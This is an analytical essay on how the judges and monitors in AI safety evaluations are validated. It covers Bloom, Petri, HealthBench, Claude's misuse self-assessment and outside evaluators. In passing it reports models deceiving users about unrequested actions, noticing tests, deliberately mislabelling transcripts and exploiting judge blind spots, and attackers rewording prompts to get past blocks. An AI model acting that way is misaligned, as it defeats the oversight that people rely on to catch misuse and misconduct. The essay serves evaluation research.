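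Bloom's validation compared 11 judges with researchers on 40 transcripts, according to Rubinlake's profile of the tool, *Bloom Assess*. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the best judge and the researchers ranked the transcripts, has a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.93. Because the best judge was chosen using the same transcripts, the correlation looks a little higher than it would on new ones.

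This check supports using Bloom to rank transcripts, but not to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. A judge that gave every transcript two points too many would still rank them perfectly. But an auditor who counted every score of 7 or more as a case would then include transcripts that deserved a 5 or 6. To validate the frequency estimate, the researchers would have to report how often the judge's and raters' scores fell on the same side of the cut-off.

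Bloom also passed a known-groups test. For nine of ten quirks, its scores separated ordinary models from copies instructed to show the quirk. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed copy, so the judge seems to have been right there too. Reading transcripts from the nine successes would have been a useful further check, because an instructed model may exaggerate its quirk and be much easier to catch than a model that acquired one in training.

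HealthBench's check was much larger. Its grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.71. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common answer. The score is hard to interpret on its own, but OpenAI also measured how well individual physicians matched their colleagues, and GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician on five of seven themes. This is close to the comparison a validation needs, because it tests the grader and physicians against the same kind of labels.

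But those labels cover only 34 criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. HealthBench has more than 48,000 criteria, most of them written for a single conversation. The published check doesn't cover these conversation-specific criteria. GPT-4.1 may grade them more accurately, because it's easier to check whether an answer mentions a specific symptom than whether it is suitably cautious.

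Neither result applies to Petri, whose rubrics cover different behaviours. Anthropic has since integrated Bloom with Petri, but 40 transcripts scored under Bloom's prompts don't validate Petri's 38 dimensions.

### Indirect evidence for Petri's judge

One of Anthropic's experiments with Petri provides some evidence about a single behaviour, whistleblowing. The auditor placed models in fictional companies where they came across wrongdoing. When the researchers removed the instructions that let the model act on its own, the judge's whistleblowing scores dropped for every model tested. GPT-5's average fell from about 0.25 to below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

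That is what a valid measure of whistleblowing should show. However, the judge could see the whole transcript, including the instructions, so it might have scored the same conduct higher when the instructions told the model to act freely. The researchers could test this by changing only the instructions in a transcript where the model reports the company, then scoring both versions.

In Petri 2.0, two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every target model, and three judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) each scored all 362 transcripts, producing 1,086 scores per model. Because six of these scores come from each seed, they contain less information than 1,086 independent scores would. If scores from the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, the full set is equivalent to about 310 independent scores.

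The panel also had one judge each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but none from xAI, whose Grok 4 scored unusually high for deceiving users. If judges favour models from their own provider, as GPT-5.5 may have done in the study of medical answers, Grok would be at a disadvantage. Anthropic could publish each judge's scores separately so that readers could check for this bias.

Its reading of Grok's transcripts was more convincing. Grok repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned, which makes it unlikely that Grok's score was just an effect of the panel. Comparing Grok with other models would also require reading some of their low-scoring transcripts, in case the judges had missed the same pattern there.

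### Accuracy against a stronger classifier

Sometimes a lab tests a classifier against another classifier instead of against people. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude review each conversation for misuse right after it replies. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation, whether Claude refused, and the reasons for its assessment.

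Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 by comparing its flags with those of a stronger classifier. The model caught 78% of the conversations the stronger classifier flagged and 94% of those it marked as high priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% is the model's sensitivity if the stronger classifier is always right.

A hypothetical set of 10,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, shows how much depends on that condition. The stronger classifier flags 100 conversations, of which 70 are harmful, so it misses 30 harmful ones. Self-assessment flags 78 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, which matches the published percentages. In the worst case, the 22 it leaves out are all harmful and it flags none of the 30 that the stronger classifier missed, so it catches 48 of the 100 harmful conversations. In the best case, it catches all 100, yet the published figures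 are the same.

The two classifiers may well miss the same conversations, because a stronger model helped to train self-assessment. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview wrote the training examples, and later training rewarded Claude for assigning priorities similar to Mythos Preview's. If this training led self-assessment to miss the same 30 harmful conversations as the stronger classifier, it could catch at most the other 70.

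Claude's self-assessment generalised to types of harm missing from its training examples. When Anthropic removed all the examples of cyberattacks or fraud, self-assessment still flagged nearly as many of those cases as before, including more than 80% of the fraud. However, a classifier still provided the reference standard.

An engineer who already trusts the stronger classifier can use the comparison to roughly estimate what would be lost by replacing much of its work with self-assessment. The replacement would save computing, because self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computing needed to run Claude, while a separate safety model has to read the whole conversation again. But the news report describes the 78% as the share of potential violations caught, which would be true only if the stronger classifier were right about all of them.

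Most self-assessment flags could be false alarms, even by the stronger classifier's standard. If the stronger classifier would flag one conversation in a thousand, self-assessment would have a precision of about 7%. Anthropic deals with this by grouping flags by organisation every night and sending accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team. False alarms rarely accumulate on one account, though a crime novelist might trigger them every day.

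In one investigation, self-assessment found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A tool that finds cases like this is worth running, whatever its true sensitivity.

O'Shei (2026) warns in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a prompt that has talked Claude into helping with something harmful may also affect Claude's review of the same conversation, whereas a separate classifier is at least isolated from that first success. When Anthropic tested blocking attacks in real time, determined attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what triggered a block and try other wordings. Attackers can't see the flags Claude makes in the background, so they have less to learn from. Still, the 78% is not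 an estimate of how many skilled attackers self-assessment would catch. To estimate that, Anthropic could have people confirm a set of successful attacks and count how many of them Claude flags.

### Judges that point people to transcripts

The labs have a good defence for using judges that nobody has validated thoroughly. They use the judges mainly to find transcripts for people to read, and those readers decide what happened. Anthropic described Petri this way from the start. It found the tool most valuable when researchers combined the scores with careful reading, and it argued that a case of concerning behaviour is informative whatever the average scores are.

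Having people read the transcripts that a judge flags works for claims about what a model has done. If a person reads a transcript and confirms that the model lied about deleting a file, the judge's error rate no longer matters to that finding. Human review works less well for claims that a model rarely or never does something, because nobody reads the transcripts the judge doesn't flag.

Anthropic used both a model and staff to check for misuse after discovering that its bioweapon filters had been off during many contractors' chats. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed every message people sent in the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff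 read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random 30 from red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

Reading all 62 transcripts establishes what was in them, assuming the staff judged them correctly. The 30 red-teaming transcripts are weaker evidence about the other 348, since as many as 34 of the 378 could be concerning even if none of those 30 were. That matters because Anthropic acknowledges that someone dangerous could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors before April 2026.

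Reading a small sample of unflagged transcripts would make the defence stronger, at least for Petri. Suppose an auditor runs the 362 conversations from Petri 2.0 on a new model and reads the 20 with the highest deception scores. The auditor then reads a random 60 of the other 342 and finds no deception. This limits the number of deceptive transcripts the judge could have missed among the 342 to about 15. For real conversations in which harm may occur once in 100,000, a random sample this small would be useless, and the auditor would have to plant known cases instead.

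### When relative scores survive a biased judge

The other part of the defence is that a biased judge can still rank models correctly. Anthropic makes a related point about Petri 2.0, saying that scores are mainly meaningful in relative terms because the absolute values depend on how many seeds give a model the opportunity to misbehave. Suppose that 20 of the original 111 seeds give a model an opportunity to deceive, and it deceives in four of them. Its deception rate is 3.6%. If the 70 seeds added in version 2.0 gave it no further opportunity, the rate would fall to 2.2% with no change in the model.

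A simple formula shows when the ranking survives:

average score from the judge = *a* + *b* × true average

Here *a* is the judge's general harshness and *b* is how strongly its scores respond to real differences. If *a* and *b* are the same for every model and *b* is positive, the judge ranks the models correctly even if every score is too high. The ranking can be wrong if *a* differs between models, as with the classifier that labeled a confident style as deception.

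A judge's leniency towards one model's style matters more when scores are close. In the first Petri results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both scored about 0.15 for misaligned behaviour, with Sonnet slightly lower, while GPT-4o scored above 0.40. If the judge was 0.05 more lenient towards Sonnet's style, correcting for that would raise Sonnet's score above GPT-5's but leave it far below GPT-4o's. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than GPT-4o in these scenarios than that it was the lowest-risk model of all.

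The ranking of two models can depend on the choice of scenarios, even when the judge is perfectly fair. Suppose model A deceives in 10% of coding scenarios and 2% of advice scenarios, and model B in 4% and 6%. With equal numbers of each scenario, A looks worse overall (6% against 5%). If three-quarters of the scenarios are about advice, B looks worse (5.5% against 4%). Anyone choosing between the two models should look at the scores for the kind of work they need.

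Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which Anthropic said complicated precise comparisons. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seeds to be more realistic and added a classifier that asks the auditor to redo implausible messages. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed signs of recognising a test by a median of 47%. But several models also took fewer unrequested actions. Researchers read the transcripts and found that this was probably because some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave, which now came later and among more mundane material. Even if a judge scored all of these transcripts correctly, the lower scores would not mean that the models were safer.

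### When developers train towards the judge

Both defences weaken if developers use the same scores to decide which version of a model to release. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues, in a critique of Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, that if developers run the tests on many snapshots of a model and adjust its training until it mostly passes, the released model is guaranteed to pass. Its pass is then much weaker evidence that the tests would catch a misaligned model.

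Chance causes some of this problem. Suppose ten snapshots all deceive users in 5% of scenarios, and the judge's estimate for each is typically off by one percentage point at random. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 3.5%, so a developer who picks that snapshot will think it is an improvement. Retesting it on new scenarios would reveal the mistake.

If a model had learned to exploit a blind spot in the judge, such as a failure to notice omissions, new scenarios wouldn't reveal it, because the model's score would improve on those too. Human labels from early in training can't rule this out either, because the model's behaviour has changed since then, so people have to label transcripts from the final version. Models can also mislabel transcripts on purpose. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed models doing this in simulations to influence what happened afterwards, which is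 another reason not to rely on a judge alone.

### Anthropic's advice on evaluations

In November 2026, Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*, a guide to designing, running and reporting safety tests. It acknowledges that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" just means that the model scored better on tests someone built, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". If a judge produces the scores, its errors are part of the evaluation, so a claim based on Petri needs evidence about Petri's judge.

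Anthropic gives more specific advice to researchers applying for grants to study users' wellbeing. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, it asks them to state precisely what they are measuring and what counts as a pass or a fail, and to treat needless refusals as failures alongside harmful answers. The latter would catch a scorer that only counts refusals, the weakness that SimpleAudit's checks could miss.

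By this standard, some of Petri's dimensions are much easier to defend than others. Two raters could probably agree on whether a model had said it was being tested. But the "concerning" dimension covers anything "concretely concerning or dangerous", and competent people will disagree about what qualifies. Anthropic knows how to measure such disagreement, since Baig and colleagues published the agreement between human researchers alongside the models' scores for their test of research judgment.

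Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* states that models grade Claude's responses in safety evaluations, with human review as an additional check. This is good practice, but readers need to know how many grades people reviewed, whether they saw the model's grade first, and how often they disagreed with it.

### What outside evaluators can now check

Until recently, outsiders had to take most of this on trust. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report. They could assess whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, but they could not label the underlying transcripts themselves. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

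Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement in October. A METR team now has access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. The team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analyses, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

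OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms and argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. One of the assessors, METR, will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within that run. Whether such misses occur is the question that labs' own checks most often leave open. Any cases METR finds would be evidence about the monitors' sensitivity that reading flagged transcripts can't provide.

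Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will assess whether OpenAI's models could work against their developers without being noticed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect what readers can assess. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late, since some of the most serious risks arise while a company is still training the model or using it internally. A judge validated on the finished model's transcripts may also make different mistakes on transcripts from earlier versions.

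Validating a judge takes more than access. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. METR's six people could blindly label 200 Petri transcripts for deception, with two raters per transcript. At 15 minutes per label, each person would need about two working days. Because Petri's users are simulated, Anthropic or Meridian Labs could then publish most of the transcripts with both sets of labels, and anyone could test the next version of the judge on them. They should withhold the rest so that nobody can train a model or adjust a prompt to fit the whole set.
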